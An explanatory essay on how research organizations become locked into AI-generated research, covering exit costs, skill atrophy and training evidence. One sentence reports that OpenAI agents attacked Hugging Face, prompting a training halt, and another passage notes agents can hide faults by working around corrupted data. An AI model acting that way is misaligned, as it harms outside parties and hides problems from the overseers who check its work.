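# Sources of lock-in when organizations depend on AI-generated research

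## What lock-in means for a research organization

AI research assistance is any use of AI systems to do research work, including finding literature, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, and analysing or reporting results. Much of it now comes from AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An organization that has only just begun to use this help can easily drop it. After some years, dropping it may no longer be easy, because researchers have lost the skills or never gained them, colleagues have left, and nobody can explain the code any more. An organization is locked in when it would choose another arrangement if it started afresh, but stays with the current one because it would lose more than it would gain by leaving.

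### How far reliance has gone

The best-documented cases are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies build AI systems and use them heavily in their own research.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator ahead of its stock-market listing put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at more than 90% in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The May figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The prospectus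 does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a batch of changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Anthropic's leadership had already estimated 90% or more on a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

Code is only part of research, and Anthropic has a second measure for the rest. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works with no human in the loop (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At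 AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the measured work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that a person can supervise work in the way AL4 requires without understanding it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful, and agents running in parallel each count separately. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI repeated the mid-August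 figure in *The work now within reach*, a later essay for a business audience.

All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Both companies sell coding agents, so high numbers also help them market their products. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. The exact levels are less trustworthy than the direction of change, which is hard to doubt because several different measures at two rival firms are all moving quickly the same way.

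### Dependence is not yet lock-in

An organization depends on AI assistance if its output would fall without that assistance. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower, but even a gain half that size would mean that removing the models would reduce output considerably.

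But a laboratory also depends on its electricity supply, and has no wish to do without it. Lock-in needs something more, namely a better arrangement that the organization cannot afford to reach. Let V(H) be the value to the organization of working mainly with people and V(A) the value of its present, AI-reliant arrangement, both over the same period. Let S be the exit cost: what it would cost to return to a state in which people can do, or check, the work without the AI. It includes hiring, training, rewriting code, and the output lost in the meantime. An organization that leaves ends up with V(H) − S, and one that stays has V(A). Leaving therefore pays only if V(H) − V(A) is larger than S, and lock-in holds when

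0 < V(H) − V(A) < S.

The left half means that the organization would rather work mainly with people if it could choose afresh, and the right half means that the advantage of doing so is too small to justify switching. If V(A) is at least as large as V(H), the left half fails and the organization simply prefers AI, however large S is.

Suppose V(A) = 10 and V(H) = 13, in whatever unit the organization uses. With an exit cost of 2, it would get 11 by leaving, which is more than 10, so it leaves. With an exit cost of 5, it would get only 8 by leaving, so it stays with A, although it would choose H if it were starting from nothing.

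An outsider could not tell this second organization from one that is content with AI, because both keep using it at the same rate. Even a high usage figure therefore cannot establish lock-in. Both laboratories report benefiting from AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that the computing power it devotes to internal use of Claude compounds its gains, and OpenAI describes agents as meaningfully accelerating its research. If they are right, V(A) exceeds V(H) today and neither is locked in.

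The exit cost can still grow while the organization is content, and nothing reveals the growth because nobody wants to leave. Suppose V(A) starts at 15, V(H) stays at 13, and S rises from 2 to 5 over a few years. Then the staff discover serious faults in the AI's work, and V(A) drops to 10. If S were still 2, the organization would go back to people. With S at 5, it is stuck with the AI, because leaving would be worthwhile only if V(A) fell below 8.

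OpenAI's post has a small example of how S might creep. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance declined in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions and put the time into other improvements. The change did remove a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but it also took away a chance for people to share know-how, without anyone having to decide to reduce that sharing.

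Competition can lower V(H) as well as add to the exit cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that it will not slow down alone. The ground a laboratory loses while switching away from AI is part of the exit cost. But if its rivals keep their agents, a laboratory working mainly with people stays behind for as long as they do, which lowers V(H). Each company then prefers AI, given what the others are doing, even if all of them would be happier with less of it. An industry-wide agreement would restore V(H) but would not reduce S, because it would not bring back forgotten skills.

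### Why an organization might want to step back

An organization may want to stop relying on AI-generated research because the work proves faulty or untrustworthy. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models that help to build later models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Bodkin and colleagues add that once a flaw in research code or data has reached a trained model, the remedy is to train the model again. An organization can buy the computing power for retraining, but money is much less help in finding and understanding the flaw first, perhaps in code that no person has read. Until someone does that, the organization must either keep using results it has reason to suspect or stop work that depends on them.

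Restoration time is how long the return to human work, or human checking, would take no matter how much money the organization spends. It already counts toward S because output is lost during the wait, but it can also determine by itself whether the organization is locked in. A rich organization can hire twenty trainees instead of five, but each still needs just as long to become competent.

The second reason is loss of access. A supplier may have an outage, raise its prices, change its terms or refuse a class of work. In the spring of 2026, strong demand for Anthropic's coding agent caused frequent outages, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, and some users later objected to the guardrails on one of its models. In such cases the AI-reliant arrangement is no longer available, regardless of how V(H) compares with V(A). The effect depends on how long the interruption lasts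 relative to the restoration time. If the agents are gone for a week and people need six months to take over, the work stops for that week, however much money the organization has. If the loss is permanent, the organization has to incur S and goes without the output until the return is complete.

Someone could also order a pause, whether a government, a group of laboratories acting together, or the organization's own management. OpenAI, for example, halted some training of its latest models in summer 2026 after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and that it would expect to take part if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A pause in training new models leaves researchers free to use existing ones, unless it also covers the use of agents in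 research. In that case, the organization has to compare the length of the pause with the time needed to restore human capacity. If the pause lasts six months and restoration takes eighteen, rebuilding would yield little before the pause ended, so management would do better to wait, even if rebuilding cost almost nothing. This would work against Anthropic's purpose for a pause, which is partly to let alignment research (work on making AI systems act as intended) catch up, because alignment researchers who could not work without the agents would make no progress.

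### One model, one supplier, or AI as such

An organization can become locked in to a particular model because its staff have fitted their instructions, tests and habits to that model's quirks. It can become locked in to a supplier because its tools, data and security approvals run through that company. It can also become locked in to AI itself because its people can no longer do or check the work on their own. Much of the discussion of lock-in in the software business concerns suppliers, but easing supplier lock-in doesn't necessarily ease the other two. The three also differ in what leaving would require and how long the organization would take to recover.

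Evidence from 2026 suggests that many customers can switch AI suppliers, and that contracts would not stop most of them. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, report from the prospectus that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. According to Mint, companies use a variety of models and have shifted some tasks to cheap Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This evidence is about business customers in general, and the tasks they moved did not need the most advanced models, so frontier research may well be harder to move.

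Dependence on a particular supplier is different from reliance on AI itself. A research group that replaces Claude with a rival's model over a weekend has shown that it can easily change suppliers, but its members are no better able to do the work without AI. Having substitutes readily available may even deepen this reliance, since it removes one of the ordinary reasons for keeping people in practice.

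What an organization can switch to depends on what went wrong. Another model is enough if the defect is peculiar to one model, and another supplier is enough if a supplier refuses service. If all available models share the fault, or an order covers AI agents in general, the organization needs people to do the work. The big AI laboratories supply their own models, so no vendor can cut Anthropic off from Claude. But a regulator could, or Anthropic could have to stop using Claude because of its own safety findings. A laboratory that finds its best model untrustworthy may also hesitate to give a competitor's model access to its trade secrets. A laboratory that gives up its own models may therefore be closer to giving up AI altogether than other users who drop a model.

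### What to ask of each source

At this deepest level, several things can make it hard for an organization to stop depending on AI. Experienced researchers lose skills they stop using, and new ones never acquire them. Managers cut staff. Code that nobody on staff can explain accumulates, new results depend on earlier AI-generated ones, and AI suggestions influence what people choose to study. We can compare these sources of lock-in by how they make exit harder, how long restoration takes, and whether anything is lost for good.

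How lock-in builds up determines where a countermeasure could act. When it grows through a decision, such as a round of layoffs, someone has a chance to object, but there is no such moment when it grows through daily habit. How long a lost capacity takes to rebuild determines how early the organization has to begin, since a capacity that takes two years to rebuild has to exist before the emergency. Keeping that capacity also has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

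Permanent loss needs a separate question because the inequality can hide it. The organization in the earlier example, with V(A) = 10, V(H) = 13 and S = 5, is in lock-in. Suppose the last people who know how to do some part of the work retire, nobody has written the knowledge down, and the best human arrangement still attainable is now worth only 9. V(H) − V(A) is then −1, so by the definition the lock-in is over and the organization prefers AI, although the only change is that the better alternative no longer exists.

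## How experienced researchers lose skills they stop using

Skill atrophy is the decline of a skill that a person no longer practises. It can raise an organization's exit cost without anyone making a decision. A researcher who gives a routine job to an agent does less of that work by hand and gets worse at it. The agent's output then becomes harder for her to check, and her own attempts become slower compared with the agent's. Both are reasons to hand over the next job.

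In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described much of this process in industrial plants. Operators who had once run the plant by hand now watched an automatic controller do it, and took over when something went wrong. A practised operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. Such operators struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a faulty plant or from their own clumsy correction, and they face this problem when conditions are unusual and they need more skill than normal.

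The point about monitoring in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" matters even more for research. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the plant's operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether the controller is working. He cannot follow every calculation, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That takes a working knowledge of the plant, which people acquire by running it and find harder to recall the less they use it. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. A coding agent would likewise hide a fault if it worked around a corrupted data file so that an experiment could finish.

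The comparison with plant operators is imperfect because an operator may have seconds to respond, whereas a researcher who doubts a result can usually spend a day checking it. Slow reactions therefore matter little in research, but a researcher who no longer knows what a sound result looks like may never doubt a faulty one.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and took a test later. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely a group's scores are spread. The loss ranged from almost nothing straight after training to 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 leaves the average person performing worse than about 92% of the group did when training ended.

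Cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, showed an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Both comparisons are worrying for research, because it is mostly cognitive and a wrong answer usually does more harm than a slow one. A researcher who is out of practice might also not notice the loss, because she could still work at nearly her old pace while making more mistakes.

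A later and much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who stop using such a skill take about 6.5 months to lose half the accuracy they gained in training, and about 13 months to lose half the speed.

These rates probably overstate how much skill a veteran loses. In the 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, which typically train people to a set standard and then stop. Someone with ten years' experience has practised far beyond any such standard, and earlier reviewers considered extra practice the best protection against forgetting. The 1998 review found only a weak effect from extra practice, but just 30 of its results included the relevant information. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational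 Training*, links complex tasks with only modest decay, although it also found greater loss when cognitive demands were greater.

Airline pilots resemble experienced researchers who rely on AI, because they have years of practice but now spend most of their time supervising machines. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. In one condition, the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that indicates which control movements to make. They mostly kept to their course, height and speed, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both systems off.

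The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. In normal service, a computer tracks the aircraft's position and advances the route to its next step, and another system announces failures. Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and more serious problems when the pilots had to do these things themselves. None of the 16 pilots ever practised navigating without the computer.

The pilots took the test only once, and no comparison group had flown without automation, so the results do not show how much anyone's skills had declined. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, did measure decline. Its pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and then flew again. Their handling of the controls was barely worse, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position were significantly worse.

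Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how often a pilot's mind wandered while the automation was flying, so they suggested that attentive supervision may itself maintain cognitive skills. If the same holds in research, someone who works through an agent's reasoning and predicts its results will retain more skill than someone who glances at the output and approves it.

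### Colonoscopists before and after AI

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to showing experts getting worse at their own job after AI arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how often doctors found adenomas, which are precancerous growths in the bowel. The AI system flags suspected adenomas on the screen during the examination. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), every doctor had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the system was available on some days but not others.

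The researchers compared only examinations in which the doctor worked without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports. In an analysis that also accounted for the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI.

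Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so other changes during the period could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system was introduced, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods in ways that age and sex do not capture.

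Even if AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the drop was too fast. People in the 2025 review lost half of what they had recently learned after about six months without using it at all. These doctors had years of experience and still examined some patients without AI, yet their detection rate dropped by a fifth within three months. Inattention could lower the rate that quickly, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. An organization could probably correct inattention much faster than rebuild a forgotten skill, although a missed adenoma is just as dangerous either way. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

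### What is known about programmers and scientists

In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, reports finding no direct evidence of what happens to working scientists who let AI do their writing. He doubts that a proper experiment is possible, since nobody could assign established scientists to write their grant applications with or without AI and follow them for a decade. Anthropic's randomized trial with 52 software engineers measured what they learned from a coding task, so it concerns acquiring skills rather than losing them. The closest case of experienced office workers losing skills predates modern AI. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

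The most detailed source on AI researchers is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), for which the company surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half used it daily for debugging, and 42% used it daily to understand existing code. People need both skills to check an agent's work, so some of the first tasks staff gave to Claude were ones that had kept them able to supervise it.

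Several interviewees described losing skills in this way. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading documentation and code that don't help solve it but do teach how the system works, and that this learning is lost when Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to recall instantly how a tool worked and now has to ask the AI. Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a very talented junior engineer, and that only someone with experience could have recognized the danger.

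All of this is opinion, and Anthropic did not test whether anyone could still debug unaided. The answers were not anonymous, and staff with strong views may be overrepresented because Anthropic recruited partly through open posts in internal chat channels and interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People are also poor judges of their own abilities, so researchers may be wrong whether they report losing skills or keeping them. Anthropic cites research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Requarth points to studies in which people preferred the training that taught them less, and argues that expertise in a subject does not prevent this.

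Anthropic's usage records show that delegation grew. Between February and August 2025, in an average session, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Code design and planning, which staff said they preferred to do themselves, rose from 1% to 10% of usage. But Claude improved over the same months, and people would have handed over more work for that reason alone. Falling skill may have contributed too, but these figures cannot show whether it did.

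### The claim that the loss is irreversible

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the cycle into a mathematical model and concluded that it can end in a permanent collapse of human ability. They let H stand for human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

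The first term is learning. It proceeds at a rate α, happens only on the tasks that people still do themselves (1 − D), slows as they approach mastery (1 − H), and is faster the more they already know (H + ε). The small number ε, which the authors set at 0.01, allows for some learning from scratch. The second term is forgetting, at a rate β that applies to delegated tasks. A second equation governs delegation:

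dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄.

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also delegate more when others do, where δ represents peer pressure and D̄ is the average level of delegation.

As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: people keep full capability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. Where a group ends up depends on where it starts, and a group that drifts past a tipping point will continue to the other outcome without any further push.

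The paper reports a threshold, K* ≈ 0.85, above which human capability collapses. This threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation added, and it is the point where average capability falls most steeply as the AI improves. Capability settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. With other parameter values, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92. In the paper's equations, the skilled outcome vanishes only when K reaches 1.

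To place real systems on this scale, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional and academic benchmarks by the scores of human experts. The ratio is 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, so both are above the threshold. But medical and legal exams and short programming problems do not measure how much of a researcher's job a model can take over. Park and colleagues also warn that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the tipping point, and that K* is a hypothesis. Even the rates are uncertain, because each comes from one measurement per field. For one of them, they treated the whole fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate as loss of skill.

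Park and colleagues are less cautious about recovery. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain its abilities. In their supplement they put the time to climb from zero to half of full capability at about 2,000 time units, with α = 0.05 and no delegation. Their equation gives a much shorter time. With D = 0, the time to get from zero to a level H is

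t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)],

which comes to about 92 units for H = 0.5. A figure of 2,000 is what results from assuming that people go on learning at their initial, very slow pace until they reach full capability. In the model, however, they speed up as they learn. Elsewhere in the same paper the authors themselves give a recovery time of 77.8 units.

With a forgetting rate of 0.05, in the middle of the range tested, people who delegate everything lose 95% of their capability in about 60 units of time. If they then stop delegating, they regain half of full capability after about 55 units and 95% after about 113. Regaining the skill therefore takes about twice as long as losing it. Such a slow recovery would be a burden for an organization, but in the model the loss is reversible.

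Even these times depend on the assumption that people learn in proportion to what they already know. That is reasonable if they have only their remaining skill to build on. But every expert started with almost no skill in the field and became competent within years by learning from other people, books and worked examples. If the learning rate is instead α(1 − H), which is not proportional to existing skill, people who start from zero reach the halfway point in about 14 units instead of 92.

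Whether an organization is in the fast or the slow case depends on what knowledge survives outside its members' heads. The slow case is most plausible for tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and never write down. Once the last person who has it is gone, nobody can teach it. Park and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε above about 0.10, where the climb from zero to half would take about 45 units.

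### Relearning is faster than learning

The model's equation also contains only present capability, so a lapsed expert and a beginner who both stand at H = 0.05 improve at the same pace. Real people retain some learning that a test of present performance misses. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and found that he could relearn them in less time than he had first needed. A century later, Harry Bahrick found that people retained some of the Spanish they had learned at school for decades.

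Park and colleagues cite both when they consider a larger ε of 0.25 for individuals, which shortens the individuals' recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. The 2025 review of procedural skills also recommends that researchers separate retained skill from relearned skill, presumably because some of the skill comes back during the test.

One engineer at Anthropic is "for sure atrophying" but expects the skills to return if they are ever needed. That is probably right for someone with years of experience. How long it would take is less clear, because relearning lists of syllables or school Spanish is very different from relearning how to diagnose why a model's training has gone wrong. An organization would have to measure its own recovery time. The prospects are also better for one lapsed expert among practising colleagues than for a whole team that lapses together, because the team has nobody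 left to notice its mistakes.

### When a lost skill is no loss

The same engineer added that the skills were no longer needed. A colleague argued that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day return to how it was before AI, which the colleague did not expect. Others pointed to earlier changes in programming. Few programmers today manage a computer's memory by hand, because modern languages do it for them. Most are content with that, although one engineer observed that programmers also lost a deep understanding of memory.

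These engineers claim that V(A) will stay above V(H) in the earlier inequality. If they are right, a laboratory wastes money when it pays people to maintain skills they will never need.

The argument works for tools whose results people can check without the old skill. Someone who has forgotten long division can still notice when a calculator gives an absurd total for a restaurant bill, and can try a second calculator. People can check much of what agents do in the same way. An interviewee who could no longer make charts by hand could still compare a chart with the data. Someone who can't write a program can still run a thorough test that the program either passes or fails.

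People who stop doing a task can lose the ability to check it when recognizing a bad result takes the same knowledge as producing a good one. A subtly flawed experiment can run without errors and yield plausible numbers, so finding the flaw requires knowing how such experiments go wrong. The engineer who expects coding never to return to its old form may be right about who will write code, but people may still have to judge code long after they stop writing it. One interviewee worried more about that than about working independently. A more reliable tool doesn't solve the problem if its rare failures still matter, because people get less practice at spotting them and have less reason to look.

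People who give up one skill may also use the time they save to develop another. In a two-skill version of Park and colleagues' model, total capability rose slightly when people put all the time they saved on the first skill into the second, but only while the AI was good at the first and poor at the second. Staff at Anthropic were moving from writing code towards design and planning, but the share of Claude usage devoted to design and planning had also grown tenfold from a low base.

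### Practising without the AI

The obvious countermeasure is regular unaided work, meaning research done without AI assistance. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator where that wasn't feasible. Some people work unaided without being told to. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, and an Anthropic engineer described occasionally solving problems by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could have handled them.

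Aviation has gone further and offers a precedent for making practice official. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued two safety alerts to airlines, numbered 13002 and 17007, which Park and colleagues summarize as recommending more manual flying during the quieter parts of a flight. That is a sensible time to practise because pilots have attention to spare. Pilots also face binding limits on how long they may go without flying. Casner and colleagues give these as almost two years for flying by sight without passengers and six months for flying on instruments, which relies more on the cognitive skills that fade.

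The pilots in their study show that permission to practise isn't enough. Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation now and then. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot, and two also switched off the flight director, but none practised navigating without the computer. They practised the handling skills, which last longest, and neglected navigation, which fades. Researchers could easily make the same mistake by writing a little code by hand each week while leaving every difficult diagnosis to the agent. A laboratory's rule should therefore specify which task to practise. It might ask each researcher to find the cause of one non-urgent failed experiment a fortnight without AI, then compare the answer with the agent's.

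A lighter version would have researchers commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Requarth describes a 2021 experiment at Harvard in which designs of this kind reduced overreliance on AI advice. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, which is another reason to doubt that researchers would adopt them voluntarily.

It is harder to say how much practice is enough. Park and colleagues report that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability, but in their simulation this means an increase from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale that ends at 1. To get past 0.5, which they treat as the threshold for resilience, the simulated people had to do 40% of their tasks unaided. These figures are only as reliable as the model. The lost output is easier to estimate. If AI multiplies a researcher's output by four, as the median respondent in Anthropic's poll of March 2026 believed,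 one unaided day in a five-day week lowers weekly output by 15%, and one unaided afternoon every two weeks lowers output by just under 4%. A laboratory could measure how much skill the afternoon preserves by copying the 1971 experiment with the pilots. It would test some researchers on unaided diagnosis, have half of them practise and half rely on agents for four months, and then test them all again.

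## How new researchers fail to acquire skills

Skill formation is the first acquisition of a skill, usually through supervised practice. A researcher who debugged by hand for ten years and then handed debugging over to an agent can probably relearn it faster than she first learned it. Someone who joined last year and has always used an agent never learned to debug, so the organization has to train her from the beginning before she can do or check the work herself. Restoring the skill in her case takes as long as training a new researcher.

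Gaps in a new researcher's skills are also harder to notice than a veteran's decline. A veteran may notice that a once easy job has become difficult, and her colleagues may remember what she could do before. A newcomer has no earlier performance to compare against, and with an agent's help her output looks like everyone else's. Experienced colleagues can make up for what she lacks as long as they stay, but when they leave, the organization loses both their skills and the chance for them to teach her.

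### Skills that come with the work

Researchers pick up much of their skill through routine work. A researcher who debugs a crash learns which faults cause which symptoms, and one who has to change a colleague's code learns to read it closely enough to predict what it will do. Anthropic's staff already give Claude both kinds of work.

A researcher needs to have seen many ordinary results to notice an odd one. Someone who knows how slowly a model's test scores usually improve will be suspicious when they jump, and may find that the test questions had leaked into the training data. Choosing a control means deciding what to compare a result with to rule out other explanations. For example, a comparison of a new training method with an old one should give both the same computing power. People often learn to choose controls by choosing badly and having a colleague point it out. If an AI agent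 supplies a sensible control from the start, the trainee avoids the mistake but may never learn why the control was needed.

Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that young scholars who merely curate AI output may become unable to spot technical errors or recognize important anomalies. They offer no data for this and say they exaggerate the risks on purpose. The experimental evidence comes mostly from programming and school mathematics.

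### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Anthropic's trial with 52 software engineers tested how well people learn a new tool with AI (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). The participants used Trio, a Python library for programs that run several jobs at once. All of them wrote Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio before. Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. The trial is therefore better evidence about programmers learning something new than about complete beginners.

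Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all participants took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, code reading and debugging.

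The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, but also gives it as 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who worked without AI. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

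The gap was widest on debugging questions, which Shen and Tamkin think is because participants without AI ran into more errors. The median was three, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of the errors required understanding how Trio works. They had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Some people learned well with AI. Using screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

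| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
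| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven participants who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more capable. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the assistant caused the differences. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so making trainees retype code probably wouldn't help.

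The session took about an hour, covered one library and ended with a quiz, so it cannot show whether the people without AI would still remember Trio a month later, or whether the AI users would catch up on their next project. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which discusses this trial and similar ones, concludes that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill or show that lower engagement caused the poorer results. The trial also used a chatbot, which leaves the user more work than an agent that writes, runs and repairs the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning at least as much, but they did not test one.

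### The same model as a chatbot and as a tutor

The main evidence that a tool's design affects learning comes from a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students different ways to practise mathematics in four 90-minute sessions (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

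Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third set used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with extra instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem and common student mistakes, and told the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, the textbook group averaged 28 out of 100. Bastani and colleagues estimate that GPT Base raised this by 14 points (48%) and GPT Tutor by 36 points (127%). In the exam, the textbook group averaged 32. Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points (17%) lower, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook group.

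GPT Base gave the right answer to the practice problems only about half the time. Its errors greatly reduced students' practice scores but had little effect on their exam scores, which suggests that learning wrong methods was not the main problem. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not have solved the problem, and might have given students even less reason to think for themselves.

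Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Trainees in a laboratory may therefore mistakenly say yes when asked whether they are still learning.

GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them from students, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two features. The tutor also only prevented harm, since its users did no better in the exam than students with a textbook. Teachers had prepared its solutions, but nobody has the solution to an open research question, which is a further obstacle to using such a tutor in research. A laboratory could still build one for training exercises based on old experiments whose faults it already understands.

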